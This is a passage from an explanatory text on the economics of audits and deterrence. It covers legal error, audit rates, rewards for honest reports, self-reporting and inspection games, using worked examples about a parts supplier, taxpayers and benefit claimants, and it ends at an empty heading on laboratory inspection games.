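Economists usually credit Ivan Png (1986) with observing that both kinds of error reduce deterrence. Missing a cheat lowers the expected penalty for cheating, and condemning an honest supplier raises the expected penalty for honesty. For a risk-neutral supplier, only the difference d − e matters. An audit that caught 93% of untested batches and never condemned a tested one would need the same pF of 1,075, but honest suppliers would pay no penalties. If e is as large as d, no penalty can deter cheating, because the supplier is at least as likely to pay it after running the test as after skipping it.

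Png also considered people who can avoid the risk by giving up an activity. Polinsky and Shavell explain that raising the fine to make up for errors drives some of these people out of useful activities, and that the state can correct this by subsidizing participation. The buyer pays the extra 21.5 per batch for the same reason. *Legal Error, Litigation, and the Incentive to Obey the Law* (Polinsky and Shavell, 1989) covers errors in private lawsuits, where enforcement also depends on whether victims sue.

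Rizzolli and Stanca (2012), in *Judicial Errors and Crime Deterrence*, show that when people are risk averse, wrongly fining a given share of innocent people encourages theft more than letting the same share of thieves escape. An innocent person loses more utility than a thief from the same fine, because the thief still has the stolen money.

In a study of 192 students in Milan, each student began with money, usually €10, and could take €10 from another student at the risk of a €10 fine. In the first experiment, 48 students made decisions under several error rates.

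| Thieves who escape the fine | Honest students who pay it | Students who stole |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 29% |
| 50% | 0% | 81% |
| 0% | 50% | 87% |
| 25% | 25% | 77% |

In the second experiment, each of 144 students made one decision. 75% stole when half of thieves escaped the fine, and 92% stole when half of honest students had to pay it. The gap disappeared when Rizzolli and Stanca changed the students' starting money so that stealing offered the same gain in expected utility under both errors. Risk aversion can therefore explain the gap without resentment of unjust punishment. The fine only equalled the gain from stealing, so any error made stealing profitable on average. The experiment supports the direction of the theory, but it did not test how people respond to a 2% false positive rate when the penalty is large enough to compensate for it.

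Some mistakes do not weaken deterrence. Rizzolli and Stanca cite Lando's (2006) argument about cases in which a crime has certainly occurred but the court convicts the wrong person. Suppose the auditor sometimes mixes up two suppliers' files and blames one for the other's untested batch. If a supplier runs this risk whether or not it tests its own batches, the risk adds the same amount to its expected penalties either way. It still harms honest suppliers, who will want to be paid for bearing it.

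### Too much care

The condition above assumes that the supplier either runs the test or skips it. When the supplier chooses how thoroughly to test, errors can lead it to do too much. Schwartz's encyclopedia entry *Legal Error* (1998) gives the example of a driver who cannot be sure what speed a court will consider reasonable. Driving below the best speed lowers the chance of being held liable. Some courts will also excuse drivers who go too fast, which encourages speeding, but Schwartz reports that drivers generally end up too cautious unless courts' views vary greatly.

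Suppose a contract calls for "adequate" testing, and testing ten parts per batch is best. Most of the cost of testing is setting up the equipment, so each extra part costs only 20. Of the auditors who might inspect the batch, 10% would condemn a supplier who tested ten parts, 4% one who tested eleven, and 1% one who tested twelve. With pF at 1,075, testing an eleventh part lowers the supplier's expected penalties by about 65, and testing a twelfth lowers them by about another 32, so the supplier tests twelve parts instead of ten.

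The supplier overtests because it pays the whole penalty for falling one part short. Schwartz describes a counterexample by Kahan, in which someone builds a fence around a cricket ground but makes it lower than the court requires. If the builder is liable only for balls that the required fence would have stopped, a court that demands too high a fence gives the builder no reason to build that high. Likewise, the buyer could charge a tenth of the penalty for each missing part. Testing an eleventh part would then save the supplier only about 11, so the supplier would stop at ten. Stating the number of parts in the contract would be a simpler way to avoid the problem.

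### When a larger penalty leads to fewer convictions

The calculations so far assume that d and e stay the same when the penalty rises. Andreoni (1991), in *Reasonable Doubt and the Optimal Magnitude of Fines*, argues that this is wrong for courts that must acquit when they have a reasonable doubt. Jurors want more proof before they impose a more severe penalty, so the probability of conviction falls as the penalty rises. Applying the largest penalty to every offence may then encourage crime.

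Becker made a similar remark about judges and juries in 1968 and credited the economist Evsey Domar with emphasizing it. He noted that in eighteenth- and nineteenth-century England, the law prescribed death for many lesser offences, but the authorities seldom carried out the penalty.

A buyer can face this problem if an arbitrator has to approve each penalty. Suppose an audit can produce two grades of evidence against the supplier, which together give the same error rates as before.

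| What the audit finds | Tested batch | Untested batch |
|---|---|---|
| Log missing and test machine switched off all day | 0.1% | 50% |
| Log missing, machine records unclear | 1.9% | 45% |
| Nothing wrong | 98% | 5% |

If the arbitrator believes that suppliers skip the test on a tenth of batches, the first finding makes cheating 98% likely and the second makes it 72% likely. How sure the arbitrator should be depends on how bad each mistake is. *Quantifying Reasonable Doubt* (Pi, Parisi and Luppi, 2018) proposes defining reasonable doubt as the standard that minimizes the combined expected social cost of false convictions and false acquittals. If a false conviction is r times as bad as a false acquittal, this means convicting when the probability of guilt is at least r/(1 + r).

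Suppose the arbitrator considers a wrongful penalty of 25,000 to be 2.5 times as bad as letting a cheat go, and one of 35,000 to be 3.5 times as bad. Increasing the penalty from 25,000 to 35,000 then raises the required probability of guilt from 71% to 78%, and the second finding is no longer enough to impose it. With a 5% audit rate and the smaller penalty, the expected penalty for cheating exceeds that for honesty by 0.05 × 0.93 × 25,000, or about 1,160, so the supplier runs the test. With the larger penalty, the difference is only 0.05 × 0.499 × 35,000, or about 870, so it becomes profitable for the supplier to skip the test.

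*How to Be Reasonable* (2016), a post on the blog The Big Questions, uses a deliberately simple model to reach the opposite recommendation. The model chooses the standard of proof that best protects an average person, who might be wrongly convicted or a victim of crime. Under that standard, jurors should demand very strong evidence for a one-year sentence but accept fairly weak evidence for a fifty-year sentence. Andreoni's account of how jurors behave can still hold, because a juror facing a particular defendant may be unwilling to apply a standard that people would choose in advance. The buyer can reduce the arbitrator's discretion by listing in the contract exactly which findings trigger the penalty.

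### Remedies and their costs

The simplest way to protect honest suppliers is to demand stronger evidence. If the buyer penalizes only the first finding in the table, honest suppliers' expected loss falls from 21.5 to 2 per batch. But half of the untested batches that the auditor inspects then go unpenalized, so at a 5% audit rate the penalty must rise from about 21,500 to 40,100. If the supplier can pay only 21,500, the buyer has to audit 9.3% of batches instead, which raises its audit cost from 20 to 37 per batch.

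A second audit before punishment usually costs much less, because the buyer needs it only after a guilty finding. If the two audits make independent errors, an honest supplier will fail both with probability 0.02², or one time in 2,500, and a cheat will fail both with probability 0.95², or about 90% of the time. The penalty must rise only to about 22,200, and the second audits add just 0.40 per batch to the buyer's costs when the supplier is honest. The honest supplier's expected loss falls to about 0.44 per batch.

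The second audit helps much less if it repeats the first one's mistakes. If half of the false findings come from lost logs and both auditors rely on the logs, the expected loss falls only to about 11. The second auditor should look at different evidence, for example by retesting parts the supplier kept from the batch.

The buyer could also hold the second audit only if the supplier appeals. If appeals are free, cheats will appeal too, because a 5% chance that the second audit will miss the untested batch is worth more than 1,000 when the penalty is 21,100. If the buyer requires a deposit of 1,200 and refunds it only when the appeal succeeds, a cheat would lose money on average by appealing. An honest supplier will still appeal, since it has a 98% chance of winning. The appeal then protects honest suppliers about as well as an automatic second audit, without letting more cheats escape. But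 it does not help an honest supplier who cannot afford the deposit or whose evidence has disappeared by the time of the appeal.

The buyer can also match the penalty to the strength of the evidence. Teichman (2018) describes criminal law as already doing this, by creating special offences that are easier to prove and carry discounted punishments. With a 5% audit rate, a penalty of 32,000 for the first finding and 10,000 for the second would deter the supplier from skipping the test, and an honest supplier would lose about 11 per batch. This is worse for honest suppliers than penalizing only the stronger evidence, but it requires a smaller maximum penalty.

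Smaller penalties with more audits reduce the risk to honest suppliers but not their average loss. In the earlier example, lowering the penalty from 70,000 to 20,000 would cost the buyer an extra 15.5 per batch in audits and reduce the supplier's loss from risk by only 3.3. Refunding mistaken penalties when new evidence turns up does reduce the average loss. Rizzolli and Stanca cite Fon and Schaefer (2007), who show that making the state liable for wrongful convictions can partly restore the deterrence those convictions destroy.

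The buyer can pay for more accurate audits instead of repeating them. Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Accuracy in the Determination of Liability*, study why reducing error is worth paying for and how it changes the best probability and size of sanctions. At a penalty of 21,500, a perfect audit would let the buyer reduce its audit rate from 5% to 4.65%. That saving alone would justify paying at most 430 per audit, compared with 400 for the usual one. But if the penalty were the loss of future business that the supplier valued at 21,500, the buyer would have to compensate the supplier for mistaken findings and would receive no penalty payment in return. A perfect audit would then be worth almost 900.

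Accuracy also matters more when more depends on the result. *How Optimal Penalties Change with the Amount of Harm* (Rasmusen 1995) models a society that bears the costs of crime, careful courts and false convictions. As the harm from an offence increases, the best penalty and the best level of care can both jump instead of rising smoothly. *Optimal contract under moral hazard with soft information* (Roger 2012) finds a similar link in contracts that pay agents according to results only they can see. The more steeply pay rises with the reported result, the more tempting it is to exaggerate, and the more accurate the audit must be. Roger assumes that audits never condemn a truthful report, so his argument for accuracy does not depend on the need to protect honest agents.

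The buyer needs estimates of d and e to choose among these remedies. Schwartz thought the lack of evidence about how often courts err seriously limited the theory's practical value. The buyer can measure its own false positive rate by having auditors check batches that it has watched the supplier test, but this takes many audits. If the true rate is 2%, a hundred such audits have a 13% chance of producing no false findings.

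## Choosing which reports to audit

Someone who understates their income to the tax office or overstates a loss to an insurer is hiding a fact, rather than an act such as a supplier's skipped test, and does so by filing a false report. The auditor can read the reports before deciding which to check. A tax office can audit people who report low incomes more often than those who report high ones, and an insurer can investigate large claims and pay small ones without question.

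### Which lies need checking

Suppose half of all taxpayers earn 100 and owe 30, and the other half earn 50 and owe nothing. The tax office learns a person's income only by auditing, and anyone caught lying loses everything. Taxpayers are risk neutral.

Nobody who earns 50 gains by claiming to earn 100, so the office never needs to audit a report of 100. The tempting lie is for someone with 100 to report 50. An honest high earner keeps 70. A liar keeps 100 without an audit and nothing after one, so honesty pays if

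70 ≥ 100(1 − p), or equivalently p ≥ 30%.

With a gain of 30 and a penalty of 100, the condition p ≥ g/F requires auditing at least 30% of low reports. Half of taxpayers file low reports, so this means auditing 15% of taxpayers. Auditing 30% of all taxpayers would prevent the same lie at twice the cost.

Laffont and Martimort reach the same conclusion for a buyer whose supplier knows its own costs. The buyer audits only claims of high cost, because no supplier gains by pretending that its costs are low. Instead of auditing, the buyer can pay suppliers extra for admitting to low costs. Suppose the test costs some suppliers 1,000 and others 1,500, an audit costs 400, and the penalty for a false claim is 2,000. Without audits, the buyer has to pay everyone 1,500, because a low-cost supplier would otherwise claim to have high costs. Raising the audit rate for high claims by one percentage point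 lets the buyer pay each low-cost supplier 20 less, but adds 4 in audit costs for each high-cost supplier. Audits are therefore worthwhile only if more than one supplier in six has low costs. If so, the buyer should audit 25% of high claims, which removes the need for extra pay.

All these calculations are restricted to schemes in which everyone tells the truth. The revelation principle justifies this restriction, because any scheme with predictable lies can be rewritten to give people for the truth whatever their best lie would have brought them. Suppose that under some tax scheme everyone who earns 100 reports 80, pays 24 and escapes an audit. The tax office could instead announce that people who report 100 will pay 24 and face no audit. They would then pay the same as before without needing to lie. However, the tax office must be able to commit to the new scheme and keep auditing low reports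 even though it knows they are all honest.

### Audits that depend on the report

The theory of such schemes goes back to Townsend's *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification* (1979). One person has an uncertain income that another can observe only through an audit, which costs a fixed amount and is always accurate. The two agree in advance which incomes will lead to an audit and what the earner will pay. In the main version of the model, each income either always leads to an audit or never does.

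Without an audit, the payment cannot depend on income, because the earner would always claim the income with the smallest payment. Everyone who avoids an audit must therefore pay the same fixed sum, and the earner will ask for an audit only if it reduces the payment by more than the audit costs. Townsend shows that, under his assumptions, audits occur at the lowest incomes.

This contract resembles ordinary debt. A firm repays a fixed amount whether it does well or very well, and if it does badly, it declares bankruptcy, opens its books and pays less. The contract also resembles insurance with a deductible, where the policyholder bears small losses without filing a claim and the insurer verifies large ones.

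Townsend then shows that random audits can do better, which he considered a major criticism of his own main model. If the principal audits every low report, a liar is sure to be caught and lose everything, which is far worse than paying the amount owed. The principal can therefore save money by auditing somewhat fewer of these reports without making lying attractive. In the tax example, the audit rate can fall from 100% to 30%. If ruin is infinitely bad for the earner, the rate can be as close to zero as the principal likes, as in Mirrlees's contract.

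### Rewarding people whom an audit clears

The tax office can also go below 30% without a harsher penalty. Suppose it charges people who report 50 a tax of 10 unless it audits them, and pays them 35 if an audit confirms their report. A liar who escapes an audit now keeps only 90, so honesty pays if

70 ≥ 90(1 − p), or equivalently p ≥ 2/9, about 22%.

An honest low earner pays 10 with probability 7/9 and receives 35 with probability 2/9. The expected payment and expected receipt are equal, at about 7.8, so the low earner still pays nothing on average. The tax office raises as much money as before with about a quarter fewer audits.

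The scheme works because honest people and liars both pay the charge, but only honest people can collect the reward, since an audit can never confirm a lie. The charge makes lying less profitable, and the reward gives honest people their money back.

Larger rewards reduce the audit rate further. In every row of the table, high earners are only just willing to report honestly, and low earners pay nothing on average.

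| Charge without an audit | Reward after an honest audit | Audit rate for low reports |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 30% |
| 10 | 35 | 22% |
| 20 | 140 | 12.5% |
| 29 | 2,030 | 1.4% |

The tax office could continue like this indefinitely, bringing the charge closer to 30 and the audit rate closer to zero. In *Clause for Concern*, Garbuz, Procaccia and colleagues prove a general version of this result for contracts in which a principal pays for a second opinion on an agent's work. If the principal can commit to random inspections and pay any amount after them, no contract with costly inspections is optimal, because inspecting less often and paying more each time always improves on it. Such a contract replaces the boiling-in-oil contract's enormous penalty with an enormous reward that almost nobody receives. Garbuz and colleagues point out that these payments would exceed any real budget and deter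 anyone even slightly risk averse.

Theories of auditing therefore have to limit the reward. Kim Border and Joel Sobel (1987) put a ceiling on it. In their tax scheme, as Ball and Pekkarinen (2024) summarize it in *Optimal Auction Design with Contingent Payments and Costly Verification*, people who report more wealth pay more tax and are audited less often, and those whom an audit finds honest receive a rebate.

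Dilip Mookherjee and Ivan Png (1989) set no ceiling on penalties but assumed that people are risk averse. They found that, in very general circumstances, it is still best to audit some reports at random and reward people whose reports prove true. Laffont and Martimort note that risk aversion strengthens the case for random audits, because a liar has to bear the risk of being caught.

A small reward for honest reporting is worthwhile even when people are risk-averse, because it reduces the audits needed while the small risk it creates barely hurts them. Suppose everyone's utility is the square root of their money and an audit costs 20. Without rewards, the tax office must audit 16.3% of low reports. The best scheme charges low earners about 1.5 and pays them about 8 after an honest audit, which lowers the rate to 15.7%. A charge of 10 would lower it to 11.8%, but the reward would have to be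 about 110 to make up for the risk. The tax office would then save 0.9 per low earner on audits but pay each one, on average, 4.2 more than it collected.

Another way to limit the reward is to let an inspection only reduce what the agent receives. *Contracts with Inspections* (Ezra, Leonardi and Russo, 2024) studies such contracts for work that may succeed or fail. The principal pays only for success, and pays nothing if an inspection finds that the agent did not do the work as agreed. In one of the paper's examples, scaled up here, success is worth 100 to the principal, and inspecting for good work costs 10.

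| What the agent does | Cost to the agent | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Good work | 35 | 100% |
| Careless work | 10 | 50% |
| Nothing | 0 | 10% |

Without inspections, the principal has to pay 50 for success, because careless work would otherwise be more profitable for the agent, and keeps 50. If the principal inspects every time, he can pay only 35 and keep 55. The best policy is to inspect one time in three and pay 37.5, which leaves him about 59. Good work, careless work and doing nothing then each earn the agent 2.5 on average, so the agent is just willing to do good work. Ezra and colleagues give a slightly more profitable contract, with a payment of 35 and an inspection rate of 3/7, but it does not quite work because the agent would earn 2 by doing nothing and 0 by doing good work.

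### Cutoffs and caps

A tax office sometimes cannot afford enough audits to keep everyone honest. Jennifer Reinganum and Louis Wilde (1985) compared auditing reports purely at random with a cutoff rule, under which the office audits only reports of income below some level. They found that the cutoff rule does at least as well.

Suppose incomes are spread evenly from 0 to 100 and the tax rate is 30%. An evader who is caught pays the missing tax and an equal fine, so an audit rate of 50% is just enough to deter evasion. The tax office can audit only a quarter of taxpayers. If it picks them at random, everyone reports zero income. Taxes and fines then raise an average of 7.5 per person, half the tax due.

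The office could instead audit half of all reports below 50 and none of the others. People who earn less than 50 tell the truth. Those who earn more all report exactly 50 and pay 15. The office still audits a quarter of taxpayers, but it now raises 11.25 per person.

By the revelation principle, the office could get the same result with honest reports by taxing only the first 50 of income. Someone who earns 100 would then pay no more tax than someone who earns 50. This is a drawback of concentrating audits on low reports, and a government that cares about fairness may not accept it.

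Private contracts often contain such a cap. Ball and Pekkarinen describe a 2017 agreement in which a medical device company, Cardiva, bought assets for $100,000 and a royalty of 5% of sales, up to a total of $7.5 million. Cardiva reported its own sales, and the seller could have an accountant audit them. In their theory of how to auction such an asset, the best contract sets a royalty up to a cap and requires an audit whenever the winner reports a royalty below the cap. The audit must be certain because a cheat who is caught pays only the missing royalty, so any chance of avoiding an audit would make cheating profitable on average. If audits become cheaper, the best cap rises.

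People requesting a benefit, unlike people reporting income for tax, gain by exaggerating, so the audits should target large requests. Brzustowski and Erlanson (2024), in *Optimal Allowance with Limited Auditing Capacity*, consider a regulator that gives free carbon permits to firms and can audit only a fixed number of them. Each firm wants as many permits as possible, and the regulator wants to give it what it needs. Under the best scheme, any firm that requests no more than a cutoff gets a basic allowance without an audit. The regulator audits firms that request more at random, with a probability that rises with the size of the request. If it catches a firm exaggerating, that firm receives nothing. An honest firm above the cutoff receives its full request if audited and less if not, so it hopes for an audit, as the low earner does in the tax example.

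In an example with two firms and one audit, needs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the cutoff is about 0.16. A request that would bring 0.4 without an audit must have a 60% chance of being audited. A firm that lies to make this request has a 40% chance of receiving 0.4, which is worth the same as the 0.16 available to any firm. The scheme makes all lies equally unattractive because, if one were less attractive than the others, the regulator could move some of its audits to other requests.

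### When everyone might lie at once

*Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (Das, Yu and Zhang, 2026) applies similar reasoning to large groups of people claiming benefits or credit. The table uses the payments and population from one of its simulations. The penalty for a false claim is the payment plus 1.5, and the last column shows the audit rate needed to keep everyone honest.

| Payment claimed | People entitled to it | Largest gain from claiming it falsely | Penalty | Audit rate needed |
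|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65% | None | 2.5 | 0% |
| 2 | 33% | 1 | 3.5 | 29% |
| 3 | 2% | 2 | 4.5 | 44% |

If everyone is honest, the benefits office audits about 10% of claims. With a single audit rate for all claims, it would have to audit 44%.

Now suppose the office has enough staff to audit 15% of claims. If everyone claimed 3, it could audit only 15% of those claims. A false claim would then be worth 3 − 0.15 × 4.5, or about 2.3, which is more than an honest claim of 1 or 2, so nobody would gain by being the only one to stop lying. Economists call a situation an equilibrium when nobody can gain by changing only their own behavior. Here, honesty and universal lying can both be equilibria.

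Das and colleagues assume that people will settle on whichever equilibrium is worst for the principal, whereas most theories of auditing assume they will settle on the honest one. They prove that if the office can audit no more than a certain share of claims, which is (3 − 2)/4.5, or 22%, in this example, no audit policy can rule out everyone claiming the largest payment. If it can audit a larger share, the office can prevent this by announcing in advance how its audit rates will change with the mix of claims it receives.

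The staff limit causes this problem. If the office can always pay for more audits, it can fix the audit rate for each kind of claim, and a surge in false claims will not lower that rate. Das and colleagues show that the office then gains nothing more by adjusting the rates to the mix of claims, provided that penalties do not rise proportionally faster than payments.

An example with only two payments, 1 and 2, shows why the office should audit slightly more than the minimum. If the penalty for falsely claiming the larger payment is 4, an audit rate of 25% makes people indifferent between lying and honesty. If they all lie at that rate, the principal's payoff is 0.25. At any rate just above 25%, they are all honest and the payoff is almost 1.875.

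### When a single audit rate is best

Different audit rates save money because some false reports are more tempting than others. If the ratio of the largest gain from lying to the penalty is the same for every report that someone would falsely make, those reports should all face the same audit rate. Das and colleagues find this for benefits that people either qualify for or not, where everyone who claims to qualify gets the same payment and faces the same penalty for lying. An office that wants to make lying as unattractive as possible should then spread its audits evenly over those claims.

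The parts supplier is in a similar position, because it certifies that every batch passed its test. Unless the buyer knows that some tests cost more to run or matter more, it has no reason to audit one certificate more often than another. But the buyer can create a reason by letting the supplier file a different report or by taking past audits into account.

### Paying less for owning up

The buyer can invite the supplier to admit that it skipped a test. Kaplow and Shavell (1994) show in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* that this can preserve deterrence with fewer audits. Suppose the audit rate is 5% and the penalty is 60,000, so skipping a test costs the supplier 3,000 on average. The buyer offers to accept 3,000, or slightly less, from a supplier who reports an untested batch. The supplier has as much reason to run the test as before, because skipping it costs about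 3,000 either way. If the laboratory is closed and the test would cost 5,000, the supplier skips it, reports this and pays the agreed amount. The buyer avoids an audit and learns that the batch is untested before using the parts.

The offer also removes risk, because a supplier who owns up pays a known amount instead of facing a small chance of ruin. Kaplow and Shavell find that with this offer, the largest possible penalty is again best, even for risk-averse people, as long as audits make no mistakes. This is because everyone who breaks the rule reports it, so nobody pays the penalty.

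Self-reporting can make audits worthwhile when they otherwise would not be. The supplier in the earlier example can pay at most 500, and its testing cost is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 5,000. Auditing every batch would cost 400 per batch and save only 275. If the buyer accepts 500 for each batch that the supplier admits it did not test, the supplier will certify only the tenth of batches that cost less than 500 to test. The buyer can audit all the certified batches at an average cost of 40 across all batches and still save 275 per batch. Kaplow and Shavell prove that with self-reporting, some enforcement is worthwhile however expensive audits are.

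When there are several possible violations, people who admit to a minor one may be hiding a major one. Suppose the buyer charges 100 for admitting to a missing label and 2,500 for admitting to a missing brake test, and the supplier can pay at most 50,000 in total. Kaplow and Shavell's formula for the audit rate is

(largest charge − charge for what was admitted) / (most the supplier can pay − charge for what was admitted).

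The buyer should audit 5% of suppliers who report no violation and 4.8% of those who admit to a missing label. It should not audit those who admit to a missing brake test, since they have nothing worse to hide.

If audits are sometimes wrong, everyone found guilty in an audit is innocent, since all the cheats have owned up. The buyer still cannot cancel the penalties, because cheats would then stop owning up.

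Laws often encourage self-reporting by punishing people and companies that fail to report. For example, Kaplow and Shavell note that American companies can face fines or prison for not reporting a release of hazardous substances, and that drivers can be punished for leaving the scene of an accident.

### Auditing past offenders more often

A supplier that can pay a penalty of at most 5,000 and saves 1,000 by skipping a test will cheat unless the buyer audits at least 20% of its batches. If the buyer cannot afford that many audits, it can still threaten to audit more often if it catches the supplier cheating. Joseph Greenberg (1984) proposed this for taxes, and Winston Harrington (1988) used it to explain why firms mostly complied with pollution rules even though inspections were rare and fines were small.

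Suppose the buyer puts suppliers in two groups. It audits 2% of batches from the lenient group and 8% from the strict group. A supplier caught cheating pays 5,000 and moves to the strict group, or stays there if it is already in it. Each time a supplier in the strict group passes an audit, it has a 50% chance of returning to the lenient group. Suppliers care as much about future profits as about present ones.

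A supplier in the lenient group cheats, because cheating gains it an average of 1,000 − 0.02 × 5,000 = 900 per batch after fines. With each batch, it has a 2% chance of moving to the strict group, where a supplier that runs its tests has a 4% chance of moving back. Being in the lenient group is therefore worth 900/(0.02 + 0.04) = 15,000 more than being in the strict group.

A supplier in the strict group that skips a test risks paying the 5,000 fine and losing a 50% chance of returning to the lenient group. That chance is worth 7,500. With an audit rate of 8%, the expected loss is 0.08 × 12,500 = 1,000, just enough to make the supplier run the test. The supplier spends a third of its time in the strict group, so it tests a third of its batches. The buyer audits 4% of batches on average. If every batch had the same 4% chance of being audited, the expected fine would be 200 and the supplier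 would never run a test.

Suppliers in the strict group stay honest because they may later get to go back to cheating. A buyer might accept this arrangement for labels but not for brake tests. Greenberg reduced cheating by adding a third group, whose members are audited every time and can never leave. The threat of joining them is so severe that the tax office rarely has to let anyone in the middle group return to the lenient one. If taxpayers are patient enough, nearly all of them end up in the middle group, where they are honest.

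## Making sure the audits are carried out

Every scheme described so far assumes that the audits will take place. But if the threat makes the supplier test every batch, the audits find nothing, and the buyer is tempted to save money by skipping them. Once the supplier expects the audits to stop, it has no reason to test.

Tax offices face the same temptation. In *Optimal Tax Enforcement*, a review written at the US Treasury, McCubbin (2004) notes that when a scheme deters everyone, the tax office audits only honest people. Yet the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) was trying to reduce its "no-change" audits, which leave the tax bill unchanged, and a 2002 press release called them needless. McCubbin considers this goal misguided if audits make taxpayers more honest. As far as she knew, the IRS did not routinely estimate how much revenue its audits brought in through deterrence.

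### Three auditing games

In the lecture notes *Mixing*, Rasmusen (2006) compares three games between the IRS and people it suspects of cheating. Preventing or catching cheating is worth 4 to the IRS, and an audit costs it C. Obeying the law costs a suspect 1, and a suspect caught cheating loses F. The table gives the payoffs for C = 2 and F = 10, with the IRS's payoff first.

| | Suspect cheats | Suspect obeys |
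|---|---|---|
| IRS audits | 2, −10 | 2, −1 |
| IRS trusts | 0, 0 | 4, −1 |

In Auditing Game I, the IRS and the suspects each choose without knowing what the other has chosen, which makes it an inspection game. If suspects obey, the IRS would rather trust them, but then they would rather cheat. If they cheat, the IRS would rather audit, but then they would rather obey. No pair of definite choices is therefore an equilibrium. In the only equilibrium, both sides play mixed strategies, meaning that they choose at random.

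A player is willing to choose at random only if both options pay equally well. If suspects cheat with probability θ, the IRS gets 4 − C from auditing and 4(1 − θ) from trusting. These are equal when

θ = C/4 = 50%.

If the IRS audits with probability p, a suspect loses 1 by obeying and an average of pF by cheating. These are equal when

p = 1/F = 10%.

The IRS's average payoff is 2, the same as if it audited everyone. This doesn't require anyone to choose at random, since half of the suspects could always cheat and the other half never, as long as the IRS cannot tell them apart.

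In Auditing Game II, the IRS first announces whether it will audit everyone or no one, and it cannot change its decision later. It audits everyone and they all obey, but its payoff is still 2 because it pays for so many audits.

In Auditing Game III, the IRS can commit to auditing a random sample of suspects. A suspect does at least as well by obeying as by cheating if the IRS audits at least 1/F of suspects, so it audits 10%. All the suspects obey, and the IRS's payoff is 4 − C/F = 3.8.

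| | Cheating | Audits | IRS payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| No commitment, F = 10 | 50% | 10% | 2 |
| Commitment to audit everyone, F = 10 | 0% | 100% | 2 |
| Commitment to a random sample, F = 10 | 0% | 10% | 3.8 |
| No commitment, F = 100 | 50% | 1% | 2 |
| Commitment to a random sample, F = 100 | 0% | 1% | 3.98 |

With a fine of 10, the IRS audits 10% of suspects whether or not it can commit to a sample. Without commitment, half of the suspects must be cheating, because the IRS would stop auditing if fewer did. If the IRS has committed, it keeps auditing even though it finds no cheating. At exactly 10%, suspects are indifferent between cheating and obeying, so in practice the IRS would audit slightly more.

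### Does a larger penalty reduce cheating?

Without commitment, raising the fine from 10 to 100 leaves cheating at 50% and reduces only the number of audits. If the IRS kept auditing 10% of suspects after the increase, cheating would cost them 10 on average and obeying only 1, so they would all obey. The IRS would then stop auditing, and some suspects would start cheating again. Behavior is stable only when half of the suspects cheat, because at that level an audit is worth exactly its cost to the IRS.

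Rasmusen (2005), in *Games and Information*, gives the general rule that each player's mixing probability depends only on the other player's payoffs. The fine, which suspects pay, therefore determines how often the IRS audits, and the cost of an audit, which the IRS pays, determines how often suspects cheat. Halving that cost from 2 to 1 would reduce cheating from 50% to 25% and leave the audit rate at 10%.

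Tsebelis (1990), in *Penalty has no Impact on Crime*, applied this reasoning to criminals and the police. If the police can respond to heavier sentences by policing less, heavier sentences reduce policing and leave the amount of crime unchanged. This could not happen in Becker's model, where the government sets the chance of conviction directly. Tsebelis (1993), in *Penalty and Crime*, reached the same conclusion with two further models, one in which each side is uncertain about the other and one in which the players have more options.

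*Are Equilibrium Strategies Unaffected by Incentives?* (Hirshleifer and Rasmusen, 1992) objects that the result does not hold when the policy-maker moves first, as in Auditing Game III. The fine then determines how large a sample the IRS must audit, and so the cost of deterrence. It also argues that even when both sides move at once, the result holds only if the policy-maker has a limited set of separate options and the change in payoffs is small enough. For example, if the fine in Auditing Game I fell from 10 to 0.5, cheating would cost less than obeying even with an audit every time, so everyone would cheat. The formula 1/F would then give an impossible audit rate of 200%.

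Other critics have questioned whether the game describes real enforcement. *Does Punishment Matter?* rebuilds the game using findings from criminal justice studies, mostly British, and concludes that the severity of punishment can affect offending, but less reliably than crime prevention schemes that reward people for obeying the law. *Is the Severity of the Penalty an Effective Deterrent?* (2016) objects that the two sides' payoffs are not independent, particularly in tax evasion.

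### When the auditor keeps the penalty

A tax evader who is caught pays the fine to the government, which also carries out the audits. A larger fine therefore makes each audit more valuable to the government. The IRS's payoffs in Rasmusen's game do not include this effect.

Suppose that finding an untested batch in time saves the parts buyer 3,000 of harm, and that the buyer cannot commit to auditing. If the penalty goes to someone else, the buyer will audit only if at least 400/3,000 of batches are untested. If the buyer keeps a penalty of 20,000, finding an untested batch is worth 23,000, so audits are worthwhile at a much lower rate of cheating.

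| Penalty | Who receives it | Audit rate | Untested batches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | Someone else | 5% | 13.3% |
| 50,000 | Someone else | 2% | 13.3% |
| 20,000 | The buyer | 5% | 1.7% |
| 50,000 | The buyer | 2% | 0.8% |

Tsebelis's result holds in the first two rows but not in the last two. Commitment is also worth much less to a buyer who keeps the penalty. Without commitment, the buyer does no better than if it never audited and bore the harm from every untested batch. At a penalty of 20,000, that harm averages 400 per batch if someone else receives the penalty and 52 if the buyer keeps it. With commitment, the buyer would spend 20 per batch on audits and suffer no harm.

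*A Model of Tax Compliance with Budget-Constrained Auditors* (Graetz, Reinganum and Wilde, 1984) studies a tax office that keeps the fines but cannot commit in advance to carrying out audits. The model fits the earlier example, in which half of taxpayers earn 100 and owe 30, and the other half earn 50 and owe nothing. A high earner caught reporting 50 pays the tax of 30 plus a fine of 70, and so loses the full 100. Suppose an audit costs 20.

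If a share a of high earners lie, a low report is false with probability a/(1 + a). The office is willing to audit some low reports and not others if

100 × a/(1 + a) = 20, and therefore a = 25%.

The office still audits 30% of low reports, as it did with commitment, but now a quarter of high earners lie. After audit costs, it raises 11.25 per taxpayer instead of 12. If the fine were only 30, half of high earners would lie and the office would audit half of low reports. A larger fine therefore reduces both lying and auditing. A higher tax also reduces lying in this model, because each liar the office catches owes more. With the fine at 30, raising the tax from 30 to 40 reduces the share of high earners who lie from 50% to 40% and increases the audit rate from 50% to 57%.

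These results require an office that can pay for all the audits it wants. With a fine of 70, if the office can audit fewer than 15% of taxpayers, the only equilibrium is one in which every high earner lies and the office audits as many people as it can. If it can audit between 15% and 30%, universal lying can still be an equilibrium because each additional liar makes the others safer, as Das and colleagues found in benefit claims.

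Graetz and colleagues noted that the IRS audited only about 2% of returns. According to their model, that should have led to almost universal evasion, but the estimates they cite put unreported income at only 10 to 15% of the total. One reason may be that the IRS can also compare nearly every return with reports from employers and others at very little cost, as McCubbin describes. Such checks also make commitment less necessary, because the IRS has little to gain by skipping them.

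### Inspection games in the laboratory

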